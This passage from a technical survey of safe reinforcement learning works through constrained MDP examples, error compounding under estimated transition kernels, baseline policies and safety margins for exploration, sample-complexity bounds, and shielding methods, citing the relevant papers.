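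It remains to decide how often to visit each state. Going through state 2 is useful, because the agent collects 0.1 there and may still reach state 3 afterwards. The best policy therefore visits state 2 as often as it can while still visiting state 3 the 0.625 times it needs. If $x$ is the probability of action 1 in state 1, the expected number of visits to state 3 is

$$0.1x+0.9(1-x)+0.2\,(0.1+0.8x)=0.92-0.64x .$$

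Setting this to 0.625 gives $x=0.4609375$. The agent visits state 2 in a share $0.1+0.8x=0.46875$ of episodes, so its expected reward is

$$0.1+0.1\times0.46875+0.4\times0.625=0.396875 .$$

This matches the published optimum, which has an objective value of −0.396875. In state 1, the policy takes the two actions with probabilities of about 0.46 and 0.54. It always takes action 2 in state 2 and action 1 in state 3, and its risk is exactly 0.5.

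The table compares it with three other policies.

| Policy | Probability of reaching the unsafe state | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy without a limit | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Best deterministic safe policy | 0.224 | 0.302 |
| Backward induction with the limit of 0.5 applied in every state | 0.5 | 0.377 |
| Best safe policy | 0.5 | 0.396875 |

Ordinary backward induction ignores the limit and produces the first policy, which is unsafe. Applying the limit separately in every state gives a safe policy but loses about 5% of the reward, because it forces the agent to be careful in state 3. The best safe policy takes an 80% risk every time it reaches state 3, above the 50% limit. It still counts as safe because the limit applies to the whole episode from state 1, and the agent has a 37.5% chance of never reaching state 3. The constraint lets the agent be reckless in one state because it's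 careful elsewhere, which is the reverse of Haviv's complaint.

The best safe policy mixes two deterministic policies that differ only in state 1. Always taking action 1 there gives a risk of 0.224 and a reward of 0.302, while always taking action 2 raises the risk to 0.736 and the reward to 0.478. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove a general version of this result for processes that end in an absorbing state. Under mild conditions, a problem with $J$ constraints has an optimal solution that mixes the occupancy measures of at most $J+1$ deterministic policies.

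Backward induction is still useful if the planner penalizes risk instead of limiting it. As Liu and colleagues note, once the penalty is fixed, the problem is an ordinary one with no constraint. Suppose the penalty is 0.34375 per unit of probability of reaching the unsafe state, so each risky action incurs a penalty of $0.8\times0.34375=0.275$. In state 3, the risky action is worth 0.125 after the penalty, and the safe one is worth 0.1. In state 2, the risky action is worth −0.075, and the safe one is worth $0.1+0.2\times0.125=0.125$. States 2 and 3 are therefore both worth 0.125, so both actions in state 1 are worth 0.225.

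This also proves that the solution is optimal. No policy's reward exceeds 0.225 after subtracting 0.34375 times its risk, and for a safe policy the amount subtracted is at most $0.34375\times0.5=0.171875$. A safe policy's reward is therefore at most 0.396875. But the multiplier 0.34375 alone doesn't determine the policy. Backward induction finds the right actions in states 2 and 3 but leaves a tie in state 1, and the risk limit is needed to determine the probability of each tied action.

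### When a policy needs to remember

In the five-state example, reaching the unsafe state ends the episode. If the agent can continue after a violation, the current state may not contain enough information to choose the best action. *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of this with six states and three steps.

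The agent starts in $s^0$ and moves to $s^1$ or $s^2$ with equal probability. Both lead to $s^3$, the only state where its choice of action matters. There, action $a^0$ leads to the goal, $s^4$, and action $a^1$ leads to $s^5$. The only reward is 1, for ending in $s^5$. States $s^2$ and $s^5$ are unsafe. The probability of reaching the goal without passing through an unsafe state must be at least 0.4.

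An agent that reaches $s^3$ through $s^2$ has already failed in this episode and can no longer help meet the constraint, so it may as well collect the reward. An agent that reaches $s^3$ through $s^1$ still has to aim for the goal most of the time. A policy based only on $s^3$ can't distinguish these cases.

If such a memoryless policy takes $a^0$ with probability $w$, it reaches the goal safely with probability $0.5w$, so the constraint requires $w\ge0.8$. Its reward is the probability of taking $a^1$, which is at most $1-0.8=0.2$. Ni and Kamgarpour print 0.1, but their transition probabilities give 0.2. Their figure would be right if the agent earned the reward on only one of the two routes.

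A policy with memory takes $a^0$ with probability 0.8 after $s^1$ and always takes $a^1$ after $s^2$. It reaches the goal safely with probability $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ and earns

$$0.5\times0.2+0.5\times1=0.6 .$$

Memory therefore triples the reward, or multiplies it by six on the printed figure.

The agent doesn't need to remember its whole history. Ni and Kamgarpour add a flag $y$ to the state, with three possible values:

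- $y=1$ while the agent has reached neither the goal nor an unsafe state;
- $y=2$ once it has reached the goal safely;
- $y=0$ once it has entered an unsafe state before the goal.

The flag starts at 1 in this example and stays fixed once it becomes 0 or 2. The pairs $(s^3,1)$ and $(s^3,0)$ are now different states, so a policy that depends only on the current pair can choose different actions in each. The constraint becomes $\Pr(y_H=2)\ge0.4$, where $y_H$ is the flag's value at the end. This probability is the expected value of a signal that equals 1 if the flag ends at 2 and 0 otherwise, so the problem is again a constrained MDP that the linear program can solve. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the best Markov policy for the enlarged problem is as good as the best policy with full memory in the original one. The program has at most three times as many variables as before.

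Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, point out that a record of past violations is needed only if the process continues after a violation. Mazumdar and colleagues allow this in their general model, but their method for recovering the policy is then incorrect. Their program keeps one occupancy table for the time before the agent first reaches an unsafe state or the goal, and another for the time after a violation. Together the tables record whether a violation has occurred, as a flag would, but the formula for the policy adds them before normalising, which discards that information.

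The six-state example shows the effect if $s^5$ leads to the goal, as their model requires. The "before" table gives $a^0$ a weight of 0.4 and $a^1$ a weight of 0.1, and the "after" table gives $a^1$ a weight of 0.5. The combined policy therefore takes $a^0$ with probability 0.4 and reaches the goal safely in 20% of episodes, half of what the constraint requires. Normalising the two tables separately avoids the error. The five-state solution is unaffected because its episodes end at the first violation.

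When episodes have no time limit, a policy may need memory for a different reason. In an example by Omidi and colleagues, an agent can wait or try. Each try has a 10% chance of ending the episode, and when it does, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and an unsafe state with probability 0.1. Suppose the limit on risk is 0.09. A stationary policy uses the same probabilities at every step, so if it has any chance of trying at each step, it eventually ends the episode and its total risk is 0.1. The only safe stationary policy therefore waits forever. Another policy tosses a weighted coin once at the start to decide whether to try until the episode ends or never try. With a 90% chance of trying, its risk is 0.09 and it reaches the goal with probability 0.81. Mazumdar and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no deterministic policy can stay among the ordinary states forever.

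### Where the transition probabilities enter the program

The kernel $P$ appears in only a few parts of the calculation:

| Part of the calculation | Fixed horizon, limit on expected cost | Episode ends at the goal or an unsafe state, limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No $P$ | No $P$ |
| Starting state | No $P$ | No $P$ |
| Flow constraints | $P$ in every equation from step 2 onwards | $P$ in the equation for every ordinary state |
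| Safety constraint | No $P$ | $P$ in the one-step risks $\kappa(s,a)$ |
| Recovering the policy from $q$ | No $P$ | No $P$ |

Adding a flag enlarges the transition kernel but introduces no new unknown probabilities, because a fixed rule sets the flag once the next state is known.

With a fixed horizon, the safety constraint depends on $P$ only through the flow constraints. These determine how often the agent is expected to visit each state, and an error at one step carries over to every later step. The program therefore guarantees that the cost stays below $b$ only under the kernel in its flow constraints, which for a learner is an estimate.

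## Why is learning harder than planning?

In the plug-in approach, a learner solves the linear program as if its estimate of the kernel were exact. Mazumdar and colleagues describe three ways this approach fails. The program may have no solution, its solution may be unsafe in the real environment, and the learner may explore too little to discover its mistakes.

### When an estimate replaces the kernel

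Suppose the warehouse cart has taken each aisle ten times and estimates the risk of a bump in each aisle from the number of bumps it had there. The true risks are 0.1 in the long aisle and 0.3 in the short one, and the limit is 0.2.

If the cart has hit a shelf at least three times in each aisle, which happens about 4% of the time, both estimates are above 0.2 and no policy appears safe. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning with Safety Constraints* that this problem never arises in planning without a safety limit, because every estimated kernel has a best policy. Their program can use any kernel within the statistical error of the estimate. The true kernel is very probably among these, so the program almost always has a solution if the real problem has one. But it may use a kernel that makes a policy look safer than it is, so their guarantee allows small violations.

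The program is much more likely to return an unsafe policy than to find no solution. In 38% of cases, the cart hits a shelf at most twice in its ten trips down the short aisle. The program then sends it that way every time, at a true cost of 0.3. Optimisation makes such errors more likely to lead to an unsafe policy, because the best safe policy usually uses up the whole limit, leaving no room for an underestimate, and because the program tends to select policies whose estimated costs are low by chance.

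*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) shows that an agent that doesn't know the transition kernel can't ensure safety by planning with the average of the possible kernels. Suppose the agent has to return through a gate that is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged kernel, each push opens the gate with probability one half, independently of earlier pushes, so ten pushes almost certainly succeed. In reality, the agent has a one-half chance of being stuck, however often it pushes.

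With too little exploration, a program can fail to correct a bad estimate. Suppose the warehouse also has a middle aisle that earns 0.9 and has a risk of 0.1. The cart hit a shelf on its only trip there, so the program estimates the risk at 1. The short aisle then appears safer and more rewarding, so the program never chooses the middle one again and the estimate never changes. Even with perfect estimates for the other two aisles, the program earns 0.8 per trip, while splitting trips between the middle and short aisles would earn 0.95 within the same limit.

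### How small errors add up

The cart makes only one risky move per trip, so its errors do not build up. Errors can become large in longer episodes.

Let $\eta$ be the largest one-step error, meaning the most by which the estimated and true kernels can differ in the probability of any set of next states. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* uses a standard formula for the resulting error in a policy's predicted value. For the safety cost it reads

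$$\hat V_c^{\pi}-V_c^{\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P_h(s'|s_h,a_h)-P_h(s'|s_h,a_h)\big)\,\hat V_{c,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

Each term multiplies the kernel's error at one step by the predicted cost of the rest of the episode. After step $h$, that cost is at most $H-h$, so the total error is at most

$$\eta\,\big[(H-1)+(H-2)+\dots+1\big]=\frac{\eta H(H-1)}{2}.$$

Doubling the length of the episode roughly quadruples this bound. The growth is slower if only the final state matters. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a bound of $\min\{1,H\eta\}$ on the error in the probability of any outcome after $H$ steps. Even so, a one-step error of 0.01 could hide a 10% risk of disaster in a ten-step episode.

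The quadratic bound is too pessimistic for long episodes. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) explain that the usual proof lets the same probability go astray more than once. They track how much probability the two kernels still place on the same states. Each step preserves at least a share $1-\eta$ of this overlap, so the error in predicted cost is at most

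$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[1-(1-\eta)^t\big].$$

A two-state example reaches this bound exactly. According to the estimated kernel, a robot on a path always stays on it. In reality, it slips off with probability $\eta$ at each step, can't return, and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends off the path. With $\eta=0.01$, the figures are:

| Steps in the episode | Predicted cost | True cost | Quadratic bound on the error |
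|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0 | 36.6 | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 4,995 |

A learner could easily mistake a risky path for a safe one. A robot that slips once in 100 steps on average has a 37% chance of taking 100 steps on the path without slipping, and it would then estimate the risk as zero from its count of slips.

Errors can also grow with the horizon in methods that never estimate the transition kernel. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes error growth proportional to the horizon as the best achievable in general. Error grows at least this fast for almost all algorithms that learn from single transitions, including many that don't estimate the kernel.

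More data reduces the error, but slowly. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues show that with $n$ samples of every state-action pair, and $n$ large enough, the error in any policy's predicted cost is at most $\sqrt{32SH^3/n}$. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many samples, and keeping it constant while the horizon doubles takes eight times as many. Their calculation assumes a simulator. Without one, a learner must collect its samples by acting in the environment, and the safety limit restricts which states it may visit.

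### Why the first policy needs outside knowledge

The learner has no data before its first episode. This is a difficulty even in a problem with one state and one step, which Liu and colleagues identify as the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs.

Take two actions, left and right, and a limit $b$ below one half. In environment A, left costs 1 and right costs 0. In environment B, the costs are the other way round. Let $x$ be the probability that the learner's first policy goes left. Since the learner has seen nothing, $x$ can't depend on which environment it is in. The policy's expected cost is

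$$x\ \text{ in environment A},\qquad 1-x\ \text{ in environment B}.$$

The two costs add up to 1, so one of them is at least one half, which is above the limit. Every first policy is therefore unsafe in at least one of the environments, even though each environment has an action with zero cost.

Picking the first policy at random doesn't help. No policy is safe in both environments, so the probability of picking a safe policy for A and the probability of picking a safe policy for B add up to at most 1. The learner therefore fails in at least one environment with probability at least one half, far above any acceptable $\delta$. With more actions, the argument covers higher limits. For example, if one of ten actions is harmless and the others cost 1, it works for any limit below 0.9.

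*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a similar problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. An agent that tries an unfamiliar action therefore risks permanent low reward, but one that avoids it may miss the high reward.

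The learner therefore needs some outside knowledge, usually a baseline policy. For the one-step problem, *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) assumes a known safe action and describes this assumption as necessary to guarantee safety.

### How a safety margin pays for exploration

A learner that only repeats a safe action learns nothing about the other actions. To explore, it needs a safety margin, which is the gap between the limit $b$ and the baseline's cost $b_0$.

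Suppose the limit on risk is 0.1 and the learner knows an action with a risk of 0.02. It knows nothing about a second action, whose risk could be as high as 1. If it plays the second action with probability $x$, its policy is certain to be safe only if

$$(1-x)\,b_0+x\cdot 1\le b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x\le\frac{b-b_0}{1-b_0}=\frac{0.08}{0.98}\approx0.082 .$$

At that rate, 100 trials of the second action take about 1,225 episodes. The wait grows quickly as the margin shrinks:

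| Risk of the known action | Safety margin | Largest share of episodes for the untried action | Expected episodes for 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 8.2% | 1,225 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.3% | 1,900 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.1% | 9,100 |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.11% | 90,100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Never |

With no margin, the learner can never try the second action, however long it runs.

The early trials are the slowest because the information from each trial lets the learner run more. Suppose five of the first 100 trials go wrong. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of about 0.20 on the action's risk, with 99% confidence. The learner can now play the action in 44% of episodes, up from 8% when it had to assume a worst-case risk of 1. If the failure rate stays at 5%, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 920 trials, and the learner no longer needs the known action.

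If the second action always causes harm, the learner should expect about 122 harmful episodes among the first 1,225, which is the most that a limit of 0.1 allows. The margin therefore allows exploration by letting the learner cause harm that the limit already permits.

The same safety margin allows less exploration when episodes are longer, because an untried action at the first step could lead to a cost of 1 at every step. With $H=10$, an expected-cost limit of 0.1 and a baseline with an expected cost of 0.02, the share of episodes in which the learner can try the action falls to $0.08/9.98$, or 0.8%. The 100 trials then take about 12,500 episodes.

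If similar actions have similar effects, the learner can instead make small changes to the baseline. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) studies this case, with a minimum expected reward as the safety requirement. Again, the learner can explore near the baseline only if the baseline's expected reward is strictly above the minimum.

The margin also affects guarantees on reward. The regret bound that Pacchiano and colleagues prove for their algorithm is proportional to $1/(b-b_0)$, so halving the margin doubles the bound.

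### When only the costs are unknown

An intermediate problem helps separate the effect of an unknown kernel from the effect of unknown costs. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows the kernel but not the rewards or safety costs. They give the example of a rover on Mars that can predict where its actions will take it but doesn't know how hazardous each place is.

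Their algorithm, C-UCRL, works in blocks within one continuous run. In block $k$, it follows the baseline policy for a fixed number of steps, say 100. It then estimates the cost of each state and action from the data so far and adds a margin of error,

$$\tilde c(s,a)=\min\Big\{\hat c(s,a)+\sqrt{\frac{\text{a logarithmic term}}{2\,N(s,a)}},\;1\Big\},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits. It raises the estimated rewards in the same way. A linear program with these figures and the true kernel gives a new policy, which the agent follows for $100(k-1)$ steps. The share of time spent on the baseline shrinks as the blocks get longer, and comes to 2% over 99 blocks.

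When the learner knows the transition kernel, errors do not accumulate. The flow constraints are exact, so the learner knows how often each policy visits each state. The error in a policy's average cost is then a weighted average of the errors in the individual costs. If no individual cost is off by more than 0.01, the average cost is off by at most 0.01, however long the policy runs.

Starting is still a problem because every cost estimate equals 1 before the first visit, so no policy appears to meet a limit below 1. Zheng and Ratliff prove that C-UCRL stays safe throughout learning with probability at least $1-\delta$, but they assume that the program has a solution in every block. They leave proving this for the first block to future work and suggest running the baseline until the program has a solution.

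C-UCRL's regret grows as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. A year later, Liu and colleagues achieved regret of order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes without knowing the kernel. The settings differ, but the comparison suggests that the slower rate comes from the algorithm or its analysis, not from the safety requirement.

### What a reset contributes

Zheng and Ratliff's agent is never reset to a fixed starting state. They assume that under the baseline policy it can eventually get from any state to any other, so no experiment leaves it stranded. In an episodic problem, the reset after each attempt prevents this.

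Moldovan and Abbeel study what happens without either form of protection. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover by itself. Most exploration algorithms assume that every state can be reached from every other, but they object that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much.

They define safety as the ability to return to the starting state. Someone may recall the agent at a random time, and a policy is safe if the agent can then return with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.8. The same return policy has to work across all the environments that the agent considers possible. If the way back is either up or down and the agent doesn't know which, the existence of a route isn't enough to make the policy safe.

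Deciding whether such a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast method that works in every case is unlikely. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check, which rules out some safe policies but never admits an unsafe one. Their method explored grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells, and they also tested it on Martian terrain.

Resets simplify safe learning. They limit the cost of any one episode to $H$, and they make episodes comparable because every episode starts in the same state. They also let the learner return to the baseline policy in the next episode and rely on its known cost, $b_0$. That cost applies from the starting state, and the same policy may be dangerous from a state the agent has reached by experimenting.

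Learning in episodes assumes that the world can be reset, but a reset doesn't undo harm. Someone can lift a warehouse cart off a shelf and put it back at the junction. After a serious car crash, the next episode may start with a new car, but the injuries remain. Plaut and colleagues write that a vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), earlier guarantees for safe reinforcement learning require a strictly safe policy known in advance, periodic resets and observed safety costs. Plaut and colleagues remove the need for resets and prior knowledge by giving the agent a mentor who shows it what to do when asked. The agent asks in unfamiliar situations and assumes that what it has learned in one state also applies in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall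 in reward compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero, but a person still has to be available throughout learning.

### How many episodes learning takes

Suppose the learner is to return a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. How much data it needs depends on whether the returned policy may break the limit slightly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives these figures, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

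| | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the returned policy | At most $b+\varepsilon$ | At most $b$ |
| Episodes that suffice | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Example with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\zeta=1$ | 200,000 | 20,000,000 |

Here $\zeta$ is the Slater constant, the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy. A baseline can't be safer than the safest policy, so its safety margin is at most $\zeta$.

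If small violations are acceptable, the number of episodes required matches the lower bound for problems with no safety limit, so the limit adds almost nothing to the data required. Ruling out even small violations multiplies the number of episodes by $H^2/\zeta^2$, which is 100 in the example and would be 10,000 with $\zeta=0.1$.

A two-action example from Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, explains this factor. Stated in terms of costs, one action earns $H$ and costs $b+\zeta$, while the other earns nothing and costs $b-\zeta$. The best safe policy plays each half the time and earns $H/2$. Now suppose the learner overestimates the safer action's cost by a small amount $\varepsilon'$. To stay within the limit on its own figures, it has to play that action with probability

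$$\frac{\zeta}{2\zeta-\varepsilon'}\approx\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon'}{4\zeta},$$

which loses about $H\varepsilon'/(4\zeta)$ in reward. With $H=10$ and $\zeta=0.1$, an error of only 0.01 in the cost loses about 0.26 in reward. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the learner has to know the cost to within roughly $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which gives the extra factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$.

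Vaswani and colleagues turned this reasoning into a lower bound for discounted problems, which have no fixed horizon and give less weight to later steps. The bound holds even for a learner with a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* translates it to episodes of length $H$, where it matches the strict figure in the table. The bound also applies without a simulator, because a learner with a simulator can use it to generate episodes and run any online method on them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a lower bound with the same factor of $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for processes judged by their long-run average.

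A safety limit also makes the statistical analysis harder. Without one, backward induction computes the value of later steps before it uses the data for the current step, so errors in the two are easy to separate. A limit on total cost makes the policy at every step depend on the data from all steps. In 2020, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues handled this dependence by requiring accurate estimates for all policies at once, which made their bound grow with $S^2$ instead of $S$. The newer method replaces the limit with a penalty on cost, so that backward induction works again, and restricts the penalty to a finite list of values so that the proof can handle each one separately.

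Both figures in the table apply only to the returned policy, which is a mixture of the policies from all $K$ episodes. While learning, the algorithm underestimates costs by design, and at the start it assigns every policy zero cost. To compensate, it lowers the limit by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, or 0.025 in the example, which is enough to make the mixture safe but not every individual episode.

The strict figure therefore measures how much data it takes to identify a good safe policy, not how long it takes to collect that data safely. A learner that keeps every episode safe can also return the mixture of its policies, which has no violation. The same lower bound applies to this learner, except for any advantage it gains from knowing its baseline policy in advance.

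## What must the learner know before its first episode?

A learner with no information can't be sure that its first policy is safe, as the one-step problem with two actions showed. Because it doesn't know the transition kernel, it needs some other information in its place. The proposed substitutes differ in how much prior knowledge they require and how hard that knowledge is to get.

| What the learner knows | What this allows | Where the knowledge could come from |
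|---|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy and its exact cost | Safe exploration from the first episode | An older controller with long operating records |
| A strictly safe policy without its cost | Safe exploration after a period of measuring the cost | A cautious rule-based controller |
| One low-risk action in every state next to danger, and a maximum episode length | A baseline policy | Knowledge of how to stop or back away, and a time limit |
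| The transition probabilities that matter for safety | Safe policies computed without a trial | A map of hazards or a physical model |
| A conservative policy, and smooth dynamics | Safe exploration with continuous states | Recorded data, or a simulator with a known error |
| Only that a strictly safe policy exists | Learning with a limited total of violations | General plausibility |

### A baseline policy and its cost

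Most guarantees of episode-wise safety start from a baseline policy whose expected cost $b_0$ is strictly below the limit $b$. Liu and colleagues assume that the learner has this policy and knows the exact value of $b_0$. The learner can then follow the policy safely in the first episode and use $b_0$ to work out how much risk it can add.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same knowledge. Its learner balances several rewards but has the usual safety constraint. In the first episode, the learner uses a weighted coin toss like that of S-OPS to choose between following the baseline and acting at random. It sets the weight by assuming that the random policy incurs the maximum cost, $H$. With 10 steps, a limit of 1 and a baseline cost of 0.2, it chooses the random policy with a probability of about 8%.

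An exact cost is hard to come by, and Li and colleagues also show how to do without it. The learner first runs only the baseline and averages the costs it observes. With one constraint, the average $\bar b_0$ after $t$ episodes is very probably within

$$u_t=H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4K/\delta)}{2t}}$$

of the true cost. The learner stops measuring as soon as $b-\bar b_0\ge 3u_t$, and from then on it treats $\bar b_0+u_t$ as the baseline's cost. With high probability this figure is no lower than the true cost and still leaves at least half of the true safety margin. The measuring phase lasts at most

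$$1+\frac{8H^2\ln(4K/\delta)}{(b-b_0)^2}$$

episodes, all of them safe because they all follow the baseline. In the example, with $K=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 22,000 episodes in which the learner earns only the baseline's reward. With a tenth of the margin, the bound would be a hundred times larger and exceed the whole run.

### Building a baseline from safe actions

Mazumdar and colleagues assume the learner knows less than a whole policy. In their problem, the probability of reaching a forbidden state before the goal must be at most $p$. They call the states from which the agent can step directly into a forbidden one "proxy states". For each proxy state, the learner knows one action that leads directly to a forbidden state with probability at most $h$. It also knows that no episode lasts longer than $T_{\max}$ steps.

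The baseline plays the safe action with probability $q$ in every proxy state and divides the remaining $1-q$ equally among the other actions. The learner knows nothing about those, so it has to assume that they always lead to a forbidden state. The risk of a single step is then at most

$$qh+(1-q)\cdot1=1-q(1-h).$$

Away from the proxy states no forbidden state is within reach, so the agent can act at random. The probability that at least one step goes wrong is no larger than the sum of the one-step risks, so the policy is safe if

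$$T_{\max}\,\big[1-q(1-h)\big]\le p,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q\ \ge\ \frac{1-p/T_{\max}}{1-h}.$$

Since $q$ can't exceed 1, the safe action's own risk $h$ can be at most $p/T_{\max}$. For $p=0.5$, $T_{\max}=5$ and $h=0$, the formula gives $q\ge0.9$. The risk is then at most 0.1 per step and at most 0.5 over five steps.

These are the settings of the five-state example, where action 2 is the safe action in states 2 and 3. The baseline takes it 90% of the time there and tosses a fair coin in state 1, which makes states 2 and 3 equally likely to come next. The risk from state 3 is $0.1\times0.8=0.08$. From state 2 it is $0.08+0.9\times0.2\times0.08=0.0944$, because the safe action may lead on to state 3. The baseline's risk is therefore

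$$p_s=0.5\times0.0944+0.5\times0.08=0.0872 .$$

Mazumdar and colleagues report 0.116, but their transition probabilities give 0.0872. Both figures are far below 0.5, because the derivation allows for five dangerous steps while the agent faces at most two. The baseline earns about 0.232, or 58% as much as the best safe policy.

A learner that doesn't know the kernel can't calculate the baseline's risk of 0.0872. It can infer from $q=0.9$ only that the risk is at most 0.5, which guarantees no safety margin. This is a problem for the algorithms of Mazumdar and colleagues, which use the margin $p-p_s$ to set their exploration bonus. A more cautious baseline with $q=0.95$ would solve it, because the risk would be at most $5\times0.05=0.25$ and the margin at least 0.25. The learner could also run the baseline to measure its risk.

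The learner must also be given a bound on episode length. The assumption that every episode ends eventually does not imply that a bound exists, although Mazumdar and colleagues infer one from it. A robot with a 10% chance of finishing at each step is certain to finish eventually, but it may take more than any given number of steps. An imposed time limit would supply the bound. Long episodes make the condition on the safe action strict. With a 1% limit and 100 steps, that action's risk may be at most 0.01%.

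Their 2024 algorithm needed an action with no risk in each proxy state. They relaxed this requirement because such actions may not exist in practice. If the learner can't tell which states are proxy states, it has to treat every ordinary state as one, so it needs a safe action in each of them. In their experiment, knowing the proxy states lowered the total regret, averaged over five runs.

### Knowing the part of the world that matters for safety

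A robot's designers may know where the stairs are without knowing where the robot will have to go. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) assumes this kind of knowledge. Its learner starts with an abstract model that groups states that are equivalent for safety. Two states can share a group only if every action has the same safety cost in both and the same probabilities of leading to each group. The learner knows these costs and probabilities, but not the rewards or the full transition kernel.

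When a list of variables describes the state, one can build the abstract model by starting with the variables on which the safety cost depends directly, adding every variable that influences them, and repeating until no new ones appear. The model can omit the rest.

One example has two steps. Whatever the agent does first, it lands in state X with probability 0.9 and in state Y with probability 0.1. In the second step, action $a$ has a cost of 1 in either state, and action $b$ has no cost. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 only in X, and $b$ gives a reward of 1 only in Y. The limit on expected cost is 0.1. X and Y are equivalent for safety, so the abstract model merges them and the learner doesn't need to know the probability of landing in each.

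A policy based on the merged state takes $a$ with probability 0.1. Its cost is exactly 0.1 whatever the unknown probability is, and its reward is $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$. The best safe policy always takes $b$ in Y and takes $a$ in X with probability $0.1/0.9$, which earns 0.2. But computing this policy requires knowing that the probability of X is 0.9. A learner that estimated it as 0.8 would take $a$ in X with probability $0.1/0.8$, and its true cost would be 0.1125.

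The AlwaysSafe algorithm computes both an abstract and a detailed policy with one linear program. The learner uses the detailed policy only if its cost stays within the limit under every kernel that fits the data, and otherwise falls back on the abstract one. The best safe policy rarely passes this test, because its cost usually equals the limit. The most successful version of AlwaysSafe therefore lowers the limit in the program until the resulting policy passes. If the learner knows that the probability of X is between 0.85 and 0.95, it has to lower the limit by about 11%, and the resulting policy earns about 0.195.

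Simão and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times in three small environments. All versions of AlwaysSafe stayed within the safety limit. In the two environments where the abstract model left out some information, only the version that lowers the limit step by step reached the optimal reward. In the third, a grid with a cliff, an optimistic algorithm by Efroni and colleagues exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes. This comparison favored AlwaysSafe, which had the full transition kernel from the start because both grid coordinates affect the safety cost and the abstract model therefore merged no states.

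*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also assumes known safety dynamics, but it replaces the linear program with a method that copes with more states. A shield is a filter that restricts which actions an agent may take. To build one, the method first computes an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. It then adds a risk allowance $u$ to the state, which starts at the limit $p$. At every step the agent chooses how to act and also sets an allowance $\alpha(s')$ for each possible next state, subject to two rules:

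$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\alpha(s')\le u,\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

The average of the new allowances can't exceed the current allowance, and no state may get less than it needs. Under these two constraints, any policy that depends only on the current state and allowance is safe, so an ordinary learning algorithm can search for the one with the highest reward.

In the five-state example, the best safe policy gives state 3 an allowance of 0.8 and state 2 an allowance of $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. It visits them next with probabilities 0.53125 and 0.46875, and

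$$0.53125\times0.8+0.46875\times0.16=0.5 .$$

The shield therefore permits the 80% gamble in state 3, which a separate limit of 0.5 in every state would forbid.

The largest experiment was a version of the game Pacman with one ghost, a 1% limit on the probability of being caught and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Even without the coins, the safety model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training in this and the smaller environments. Compared with an unrestricted agent, it took longest in the environment where the shortest path to the goal crossed lava. Two standard algorithms for constrained learning, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, appeared to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every environment.

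*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the safety dynamics are known, and describes this assumption as strong. Without this knowledge, an agent has to learn the dynamics first and can violate safety while learning them. Starting with a safe policy that explores enough would avoid this, but the method would then need that policy as a baseline.

### A cautious policy in a smooth world

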